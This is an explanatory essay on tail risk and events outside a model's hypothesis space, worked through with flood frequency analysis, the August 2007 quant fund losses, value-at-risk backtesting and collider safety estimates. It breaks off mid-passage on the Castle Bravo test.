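# Tail risks outside a model's hypothesis space and out-of-distribution failure

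## Extreme events a model can produce and events it cannot

Tail risk is the risk of rare and severe events, such as floods, market crashes and large accidents, which lie in the tail, or far end, of a probability distribution. Insurers, engineers and forecasters use models to quantify these risks. Here, a model is anything that predicts outcomes or assigns them probabilities, including an equation, a chain of argument, a list of scenarios or a neural network trained on data (an AI model).

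When a disaster comes as a surprise, the forecasting model may have given it a low probability or may have been unable to produce it at all. One unlucky year is a poor reason to discard a sound model, but a model with a piece missing will keep giving wrong answers, even if it looks sound. Societies often fail to cope with events larger than any they have experienced or can imagine, according to *Communicating and Managing Residual Risk with Perfect Storms and Other Counterfactual Stories* (2026), a European Geosciences Union article on flood risk.

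### A river with fifty years of records

Suppose a town has written down the highest river level of each year for 50 years, and that rain caused all 50 peaks. An analyst who has to advise on the height of a flood wall fits a curve to them. A common choice for yearly maxima is the Gumbel distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a location m and a scale s. Under it, the chance that a year's peak exceeds a level x is

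P(peak > x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − m)/s)).

Suppose the best fit is m = 4.0 metres and s = 0.5 metres. Under this fit, the river exceeds 5.1 metres in about one year in ten, 6.3 metres in one year in a hundred and 7.45 metres in one year in a thousand. Nobody in the town has seen the river reach 7.45 metres, and the figure comes from extending the curve past the data.

The hypothesis space of this model, the set of explanations or distributions available to it, consists of the Gumbel curves, one for every pair of m and s. The model assigns no probability to anything outside that set, whatever the data. Each curve has a support, the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. The support of an ordinary die is the numbers one to six, and the support of a Gumbel curve is every level, however high.

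Other distributions can have an upper limit. American federal agencies have used the log-Pearson Type III distribution since 1967, and *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) still recommends it for yearly peak flows. The analyst takes the logarithm of each peak and computes the mean, the standard deviation and the skew, a measure of how lopsided the values are. The distribution has an upper limit only when the skew is negative. The logarithm of that limit is the mean minus twice the standard deviation divided by the skew. For a river with a mean logarithm of 3 (about 1,000 cubic feet per second), a standard deviation of 0.2 and a skew of −0.5, the limit is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, or roughly 6,300 cubic feet per second. The model gives a flow of 7,000 a probability of exactly zero, though nobody has shown that the river cannot carry it. Analysts blend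 the skew with values from the surrounding region because a short record gives a poor estimate of it.

Suppose a dam in the hills above the town, which the calculation leaves out, breaks on a dry day in June, and the water reaches 7.45 metres at the gauge. The fitted Gumbel curve gives that level a positive probability, but only as a result of rain. The dam break is an out-of-model event, meaning one that the model cannot produce, or can produce only by a mechanism other than the one that caused it. A rain flood of the same height would be an in-model extreme, a rare event that the model can produce and to which it gives a small probability.

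Omitting dam failure also makes the model underestimate the chance of a flood this high. If the dam has a 1-in-200 chance of failing in any year, and a failure always brings at least 7.45 metres of water, the yearly chance of water that high is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.6 per cent. That is six times the figure from rain alone. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance. England and colleagues give this formula for owners of houses and factories, who have to plan over decades. Over 50 years, the town's chance of such a flood is 5 per cent under the rain model and 26 per cent when dam failure is included.

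The town's model is misspecified, meaning that no member of its hypothesis space describes the process that generates the data. No values of m and s can make a curve for rain describe both rain and dam breaks. Some misspecification is normal in hydrology. England and colleagues write that flood records fit no single known distribution, and that they pick a reasonable one to make the problem tractable. Such a model may work well for siting a footbridge. Misspecification is the biggest problem in the tail, where there are few observations to reveal the error.

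### Checking the probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives every year a 10 per cent chance of passing 5.1 metres, the river should pass it in about five years out of 50, and the analyst can check this by counting. Counting is little use at 7.45 metres. The town has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such flood in 50 years if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, and a 74 per cent chance if it is 0.6 per cent. A record with no such flood is likely in either case, so it is weak evidence for leaving the dam out of the model.

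Statisticians compare forecasters with scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score, from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits to Good in 1952, is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. In these forms, lower scores are better.

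The Brier score is proper. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores give very different penalties when an event that a forecaster ruled out occurs. Suppose the water reaches 7.45 metres. A forecaster who gave this one chance in a thousand gets a Brier penalty of 0.998 and a logarithmic penalty of 6.9. A forecaster who gave it zero probability gets a Brier penalty of 1, which is only slightly worse, but an infinite logarithmic penalty. For this reason, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules for classification, limits its results on the logarithmic score to forecasts that give every class some probability.

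### Four ways to be outside a model

A model can include an outcome but give it the wrong probability. For example, it may expect rain to bring 7.45 metres of water once in 1,000 years when the true rate is once in 300. This is the mildest way for reality to depart from a model, but the probability is still easy to get badly wrong. England and colleagues use their method for floods with a yearly chance as low as about 1 in 500, and for rarer floods only when they have evidence reaching back more than 1,000 years. They describe a flood of June 1965 on Plum Creek in Colorado that was the largest in a 48-year gauge record, though historical and geological evidence suggests it may have been the largest in over 900 years. Treating that flood as a 1-in-900 event rather than a 1-in-48 event greatly changes the fitted tail.

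**Missing mechanism.** The model includes the outcome but omits one of its causes. The dam is an example, and England and colleagues say their procedures do not cover rivers where the analyst must consider dam failures. Less extreme examples are snowmelt, hurricanes and ice jams, which each cause floods in a different way. Where analysts can tell the causes apart, they may fit a separate curve to each and combine the results. They have done this in California's Sierra Nevada for rain floods, which occur mostly from November to March, and snowmelt floods, which occur from April to July.

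The method requires knowing what caused each flood peak. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021), a study of the Pueblo Dam, notes that the American guidelines require this. Each mechanism must also have already produced floods in the record, so the method cannot account for floods caused by the failure of a dam that has never failed before.

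**Missing category of outcome.** In this case, the event that occurs is not among the outcomes the model can return. The river model returns a water level in metres, which cannot represent heating oil in the cellars. Merz, Vorogushyn and colleagues report in *Charting unknown waters* (2015) that leaking oil tanks did massive damage in the Central European floods of 2002, which surprised residents. Forecasters who work from a list of scenarios can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", and give it some probability. This allows for unlisted events but does not describe them, so an engineer cannot use it to design defences.

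**Inputs unlike those seen before.** Suppose the analyst builds a second model that predicts the next day's river level from a day's rainfall. The analyst fits it to 50 years of records, the training data, in which no tropical storm reached the valley and no day brought more than 80 millimetres of rain. Then a tropical storm drops 200 millimetres in a day. The model still returns a river level, in the same format as on any other day. The storm's rainfall is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it was drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

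Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. One example is applying a flood record from a wooded valley after the valley has been covered with houses. England and colleagues list wildfires, levees and land drainage among the other changes that can alter a river's floods, and advise analysts to use only records from periods of fairly constant conditions. AI models have the same weakness. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will still label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other, unless its engineers have added a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

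The lorry is also a missing category, since neither label fits, and real disasters often belong to both types. In 1963 a landslide fell into the Vajont reservoir in Italy and pushed a wave over the dam, killing nearly 2,000 people. The engineers had expected a landslide and had even begun a bypass tunnel in case it cut the lake in two. According to Merz and colleagues, they wrongly believed that they could control the creeping slope by raising and lowering the water level, and the speed and size of the slide surprised them. They had considered the outcome but gave far too little weight to its worst form because they misunderstood the mechanism.

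### What more data repairs

A few thousand more years of data on rain floods would greatly improve a wrong estimate of their probability. An estimated frequency of 10 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points after 50 years and about 0.4 points after 5,000, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years.

More water-level measurements don't help the model account for a dam failure while the dam still stands. They bring the fitted curve closer to the best available description of rain, and the narrowing error band may make the town more confident in a figure that is six times too low. They also don't add oil tanks to the list of outcomes or show how the valley would respond to a kind of storm it has never had.

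A longer record can include an event caused by a rare mechanism, but someone then has to recognise the mechanism and change the model. Fitting one curve to rain peaks and dam-break peaks together distorts the curve; England and colleagues describe abnormally large skews in records that mix causes. Other kinds of data, such as inspection reports on the dam or the failure history of similar dams elsewhere, would usually help sooner.

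### Knight's uncertainty and Taleb's black swan

The economist Frank Knight's concept of uncertainty resembles the out-of-model event but is not the same. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge a factory. Knight's distinction depends on whether people can measure the probabilities, and a model can omit events in either case. The town's rain floods are a Knightian risk, with 50 instances to count, but the model still omits the dam. Knight comes closest to the out-of-model event in a brief remark about occurrences so revolutionary that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

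*Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) defines a black swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. The four types do not depend on impact or hindsight. For example, a dam break that floods an empty meadow is an out-of-model event for the rain model, but its impact is too small for a black swan. Taleb's term also does not identify which part of the model was at fault, which an engineer needs to know to fix it.

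In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, a later printing of the same prologue, Taleb denies that black swans are objective, since the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Whether an event is "outside the model" likewise depends on the model, and the dam's failure is already on the checklist of the engineer who inspects it.

Merz and colleagues likewise argue that surprise depends on who is surprised. In 2002 more than 130 dikes broke in the German part of the Elbe basin. The authorities had known that dikes would probably fail once water ran over them, but they had not considered such a scenario or warned the public of it. A survey in the town of Eilenburg found that most residents could not have imagined it. Merz and colleagues assume that people have since thought such a flood more likely, although they say its actual probability has fallen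 because the authorities have strengthened the dikes and built basins to hold the water.

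## The trading losses of August 2007: a rare event or a wrong model

In August 2007, several large hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares lost more in three days than their managers had thought plausible. David Viniar, chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, which ran one of the funds, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation, written σ or sigma, measures the typical size of a daily movement, so Viniar was describing moves about 25 times the usual size. Either Goldman had experienced an extremely rare event or its model was wrong, and we can use probability theory to judge which is more likely.

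### Three days of losses

The hardest-hit funds were mostly market-neutral. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. They lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on both days. They lost again on Thursday, when the index fell almost 3 per cent, but much of the loss reversed on Friday.

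*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds lost 5 to 30 per cent that month. Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund was among the worst hit. On 13 August, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*, Goldman and a group of outside investors announced that they were putting $3 billion into the fund, which then held $3.6 billion.

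Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of a similar kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, with larger positions in shares further from the average. Using American common shares priced between $5 and $2,000, the strategy lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 per cent on the three days and gained 5.92 per cent on the Friday. It lost only 0.43 per cent over the whole week.

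Real funds multiplied such losses by trading with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo assumed leverage of 8 to 1, meaning positions worth eight times the investors' capital. Competition had cut the strategy's returns so far that a fund needed about this much leverage in 2006 to match the expected return of 1998. With that leverage, a fund would have lost more than a quarter of its capital in the three days. Many managers sold positions to limit their losses and missed part of Friday's rebound.

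The simulated strategy had a daily standard deviation of 0.52 per cent in 2006, so its worst single-day loss was 5.5 standard deviations. Leverage multiplies the losses and the standard deviation equally, so it cannot explain the gap between 5.5 and 25. In his remark, Viniar did not specify which quantities had moved so far. Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that 25-sigma moves do not happen and that the markets had not been that volatile. Goldman may have estimated σ from an unusually calm period. If its estimate was a fifth of the true value, a "25-sigma" move was really a 5-sigma move.

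### How unlikely a 25-sigma day is

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, took Viniar's figure literally and worked out its probability under the normal distribution, or bell curve. For a large number of standard deviations k, the chance of a loss at least that big is approximately

P(loss > kσ) ≈ exp(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)).

Because k is squared, the probability falls extremely fast, to about 3 in 10¹³⁸ at 25 sigma. Dowd and colleagues compare this to winning the British lottery, at odds of 1 in 2.5 million, 21 or 22 times in a row. Commentators in 2007 had spoken of an event that comes once in 100,000 years, but this probability implies a far rarer one. The standard function in the mathematics program MATLAB returned exactly zero from 9 sigma upwards, so the team had to write its own.

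They also calculated the chance of two such days in a row, but squared a percentage as if it were a probability. The correct figure is about 9 in 10²⁷⁶.

A defender of Goldman could reply that real losses have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this in a footnote, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would make no practical difference, but they underestimate how much the choice of distribution matters. Analysts often model daily share returns with the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails. With the same standard deviation as the normal, it gives a 25-sigma loss a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000, or one day in roughly 300 years at 250 trading days a year.

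| Size of loss | Average wait under the normal distribution | Average wait under the Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 sigma | 3 billion years | 7 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |

### What one such day does to the normal model

Suppose that before August 2007 an analyst was almost sure of the normal distribution and gave the Student t only one chance in a million. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the observation. After one 25-sigma loss, the odds in favour of the Student t are

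10⁻⁶ × (1.4 × 10⁻⁵) / (3 × 10⁻¹³⁸) ≈ 5 × 10¹²⁶ to 1.

The analyst's near-certainty made no difference. A loss of this size lies within the support of the normal distribution, so it is formally an in-model extreme, but nobody who sees one can reasonably keep using the model. The conclusion does not depend on Viniar's exact figure either, since a single 6-sigma loss would bring the two models to roughly even odds.

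This result is much stronger evidence against the normal distribution than for the Student t. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the models on the analyst's list, so if none of them is true, a bad model can end up with most of the probability.

### Several days in a row

The 25-sigma losses that Viniar described on several days would also be very unlikely under the Student t. If days are independent, two such losses in a row would have a probability of about 1.8 in 10¹⁰, or once in 22 million years, and three in a row would occur about once in 1.6 trillion years.

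The weak assumption here is that daily price changes are independent. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, a study by the physicist Didier Sornette, they are close to independent on most trading days, but the biggest falls come in runs. Of the 14 largest unbroken declines in the Dow Jones index during the twentieth century, nine lasted four days or more. The crash of October 1987 took four days, with daily losses of 3.8, 2.4, 4.6 and 22.6 per cent.

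Khandani and Lo suggest that the run of losses in August 2007 began when a large fund or bank trading desk had to close positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Many other funds held similar portfolios because they had searched the same historical data with similar methods. The first fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares that the others owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares that they had sold short. As the other funds lost money, they cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction and helped cause the next day's losses.

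A model that includes forced sales explains the losses far better than a Student t with independent days. Suppose a forced sale begins on one trading day in 12,500, or once in 50 years, and always causes three 25-sigma losses. Even if the analyst initially gives this model one chance in a million against the Student t, the odds after the three days are about 30,000 to 1 in its favour.

The explanation needs other support, because anyone can invent a mechanism after the event that makes the event likely. Large price movements also tend to follow one another in ordinary markets, with no forced seller. But the calm in the main share and bond indexes on 7 and 8 August suggests a cause particular to these funds, and Friday's rebound fits a temporary shortage of buyers better than bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo call their evidence indirect. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani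 and Lo (2011) used transactions data to trace the trouble to a brief wave of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They concluded that market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily pulled back starting on 8 August.

### Extreme value theory

An analyst who gives up the normal distribution still has to choose a tail. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extends a tail past the data without assuming a shape for the whole distribution. In its most common form, the analyst chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the losses above it, and studies the amount y by which each one exceeds it. Under broad conditions, as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches the generalised Pareto distribution:

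P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β stretches the curve, and the shape parameter ξ (xi) controls how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit at u − β/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), and each equal step into the tail cuts the probability by the same factor. The normal distribution and the Gumbel curve for floods belong to this group. If ξ is positive, the tail thins out much more slowly. The Student t with three degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3. The variance is infinite when ξ is 1/2 or higher.

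A higher threshold excludes more of the ordinary days, which the formula approximates poorly, but leaves fewer losses to fit.

The fitted curve then gives a return level, the loss that a portfolio exceeds on average once in m days. If ζ is the share of days above the threshold, the return level is

u + (β/ξ) × ((mζ)^ξ − 1).

Suppose a bank has records for 2,500 trading days, about ten years, and a portfolio lost more than 2 per cent on 100 of them. If the best fit is β = 0.7 per cent and ξ = 1/3, the once-in-ten-years loss is 9.6 per cent. For the once-in-100-years loss, m is 25,000 and mζ is 1,000, which gives 20.9 per cent. With ξ = 0 and the same β, the once-in-100-years loss would be only 6.8 per cent.

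The method assumes that the process that produced the data will also produce any losses larger than those in the data. It also needs the excesses to be roughly independent, so analysts usually group a run of bad days and keep only the worst day. Researchers who apply the theory to rare failures of AI models rely on similar assumptions.

In August 2007 the assumption about the process failed. Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia's debt default caused the losses that ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and found little or no effect. Ten years of the strategy's results would have included a major financial crisis but no forced sale of portfolios like these. A tail fitted to those results would have described large losses in ordinary trading but not losses from a forced sale, much as a curve fitted to floods caused by rain doesn't cover a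 flood caused by a dam failure.

### Value at risk and the backtest

Banks have long summarised market risk in a single number, value at risk (VaR). The 99 per cent one-day VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. It equals 2.33 standard deviations under the normal distribution and 2.62 under the Student t above. The two models' probabilities for a 25-sigma loss differ by a factor of more than 10¹³², but their VaR figures differ by only 13 per cent.

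Supervisors check VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeds its VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of its international standards for banks, a bank compares its VaR with its results over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in that time. Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (yellow in older versions) and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier in the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, between 1.70 and 1.92 in the amber and 2 in the red, where the supervisor may also ban the model.

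The Committee uses zones because 250 days of results are too few to separate accurate models from inaccurate ones reliably. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that an accurate model has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more exceptions. A model whose VaR covers only 98 per cent of days has a 43.9 per cent chance of fewer than five. Both figures assume that days are independent. No single cut-off would catch most bad models and spare most good ones, so the Committee added a middle zone for results that could plausibly come from either.

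The backtest is even weaker against errors in the far tail. If a bank calculates VaR from a normal distribution but its losses follow the Student t, its losses will exceed VaR on 1.4 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent. It will then finish a year in the green zone about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for an accurate model. The backtest also counts exceptions regardless of their size, so three 25-sigma losses in one week count as three exceptions. A bank with no more than one other exception that year would stay in the green zone, although it must document and explain every exception.

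### What bank rules add to the model

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have tried to make capital depend less on VaR. The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of occasions. Unlike VaR, it reflects the size of those losses. One-day expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations under the normal distribution and 2.91 under the Student t, so it responds more than VaR to a fat tail, but not enough to reflect how much the two distributions differ at 25 sigma.

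Banks must also calculate expected shortfall as if markets were in the worst 12 months for their current portfolio, chosen from a period that goes back at least to 2007. This prevents a few quiet years from shrinking the requirement, but the stressed period still covers only crises that have already happened.

Some risk factors, the prices and rates that affect a portfolio, trade too rarely for a bank to model them well. The bank must hold capital for each of these factors against a stress scenario at least as prudent as its expected shortfall calculation. If it cannot offer a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. This rule directly addresses what the bank cannot model, but only where the bank already knows which factor that is.

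Another check, the profit-and-loss attribution test, is meant to detect factors missing from a risk model. Each trading desk compares 250 days of results from its model with those from repricing its positions at actual market prices. If the two series differ too much, the desk can no longer use its own model to calculate its capital requirement. The test can detect an omission only if it affected results during those 250 days, and a crowded position may cause no trouble until somebody has to sell.

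A stress test estimates the loss a given scenario would cause, for example, how much a bank would lose if share prices halved. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. British and EU supervisors began to require reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis. The manager of a market-neutral fund with leverage of 8 to 1 might use one to look for events that could destroy a quarter of the fund's capital in three days. For that to happen, the shares the fund owned would have to do about 6 percentage points worse than the shares it had sold short. The fund's history might contain no hint of such a loss, but a manager who looked for a cause could well think of rivals selling the same shares. The test doesn't require a probability, but somebody still has to imagine the cause.

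### The rules in 2026

Many of these requirements are not yet in force in the largest markets. The Basel Committee adopted its new market risk standards in 2016 and revised them in 2019. Canada and Japan have applied them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which keeps 1 January 2027 as the starting date in the EU. Under the same regulation, until the end of 2029, banks will need fewer observed prices to treat a risk factor as suitable for modelling, and failing the attribution test will not affect their capital. The Commission says that desks sometimes fail this test for reasons unrelated to defects in their models, and it wants to protect EU banks from foreign competitors that face easier rules.

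Britain will apply the rules for banks' own models from January 2028, according to Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028*. American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date. The derivatives industry's trade body calculated that the proposal would cut the capital impact of the internal-model rules by 59 per cent (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on final capital rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Because of the delays, some banks have put off major upgrades to their VaR models until they know when they must replace them, according to *Value-at-risk models face neglect due to FRTB uncertainty*.

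The Federal Reserve also changed its stress tests of large banks in September 2026. It will invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outside comment may expose mistakes in the models, but it may also lead banks to prepare for the published scenarios and neglect others.

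### Can anyone estimate these tails?

Taleb, a former options trader, has argued since the 1990s that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extreme losses from the data banks have. Such losses are so rare that a single one can dominate an estimate, and a sample without any makes the tail look thin. More data would help, but the amount needed depends on how fat the tail is, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

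The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. For the portfolio with 100 such losses, it is 0.13, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for ξ runs from about 0.07 to 0.59. With β held fixed, the once-in-100-years loss could be anywhere from 8 per cent to about 70 per cent. Estimating β together with ξ narrows this range somewhat, because a higher ξ usually comes with a lower β. The range covers only sampling error, not the possibility of a missing mechanism.

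Taleb also considers VaR harmful, because a low figure encourages people to take larger positions. The simulated strategy makes this plausible. Its daily standard deviation fell from 1.68 per cent in 2000 to 0.52 per cent in 2006, so a fund with a fixed VaR limit could have more than tripled its positions. Taleb would rather limit the losses from extreme events than estimate how often they will happen.

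Risk managers answer that VaR was never meant to describe the worst possible loss. In a published 1997 debate with Taleb, Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a textbook on VaR, defended it as an approximate guide to the normal range of gains and losses. Calculating VaR also forces a bank to add up risks that its desks would otherwise track separately. A bank has to hold some capital, and without an estimate of the risk it would still have to choose an amount.

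This is a good defence of the 99 per cent VaR, where the choice between the normal and the Student t changes the answer by 13 per cent and a few years of results can expose a serious error. It doesn't work well for any estimate of a once-in-a-century loss. A limit on leverage protects against such losses even if the estimate is wrong. The simulated strategy would have lost about 14 per cent of its capital in those three days at leverage of 4 to 1, compared with 27 per cent at 8 to 1.

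## Collider safety reports: the chance that the risk calculation is wrong

The figure of 3 in 10¹³⁸ for a 25-sigma loss is right only if losses follow the normal distribution. Every very small risk estimate likewise depends on the argument behind it. Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could destroy the Earth. There are no past disasters of that kind to count, so any estimate has to come from an argument.

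Critics first worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York was preparing in 1999 for collisions between gold nuclei. They later worried about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started up near Geneva in 2008.

### How physicists bounded the risk at RHIC

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways a collision might end the world. It might make a black hole that swallows the Earth. It might shift empty space into a more stable state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. A strangelet could convert every nucleus it touched into the same kind of matter.

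A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last for a while, a collision can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these four conditions unlikely and considered the theoretical case for safety sufficient by itself. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been colliding for billions of years.

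This is very strong evidence that RHIC would not make empty space collapse. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ planned for RHIC. From this ratio, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of a collapse below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, they pointed to the Moon, which has no protective atmosphere and has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei.

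Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it makes moves at close to the speed of light and will probably break up before it stops. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so they might leave a strangelet almost at rest, and it could then start absorbing nuclei.

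Dar and colleagues therefore calculated how often two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from such collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars and destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and they assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This gave a chance below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year at RHIC's planned rate. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

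The physicist Adrian Kent disputed this conclusion in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Over 500 million years, a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ adds up to a high chance of destroying the Earth. Kent also multiplied the ten-year bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸, by a world population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. Nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent stressed that the figure is an upper bound and the true risk may well be zero, but argued that people who rely on a bound alone should be willing to accept a risk of that size.

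The bound also rests on assumptions about strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues describe one way it could fail. If strangelets decay after a small fraction of a second, those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such ways the bound could fail, though none weakens the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

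### Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a very small number in a safety report. The number is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that the reader wants is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

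where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. A flaw would not make the catastrophe likely, so the reader gives it one chance in a thousand in that case too. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. It would then most likely be an out-of-model event, caused by something that the report had left out or wrongly excluded.

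The same doubts hardly affect larger probabilities. If the report had said 10 per cent, the reader's answer would be 9.99 per cent.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. When astronomers predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model is their description of this particular case, including the asteroid's position and speed and the choice of which planets to include. The calculation is the arithmetic and the computer code. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

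P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate and C that the calculation is correct. If the three probabilities are 99.9, 99 and 99.9 per cent, the argument has a 1.2 per cent chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present temperature and got 20 to 40 million years, but the true age is about 4.5 billion. His physics did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and which nobody had yet discovered. His model was also at fault, in a way that physicists could have corrected without any new theory. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of his, showed that if heat moves more easily through the deep interior than Kelvin had assumed, the same data allow an age of billions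 of years.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. A piece of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units, and NASA's software expected metric ones.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of a failed model. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. (Ord and colleagues give the prediction as 4 to 8.) Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

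Shrimp's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits the isotope lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, releasing a great deal of energy and a very fast neutron. Only 40 per cent of Shrimp's lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was almost all lithium-7, which the designers expected to do essentially nothing.

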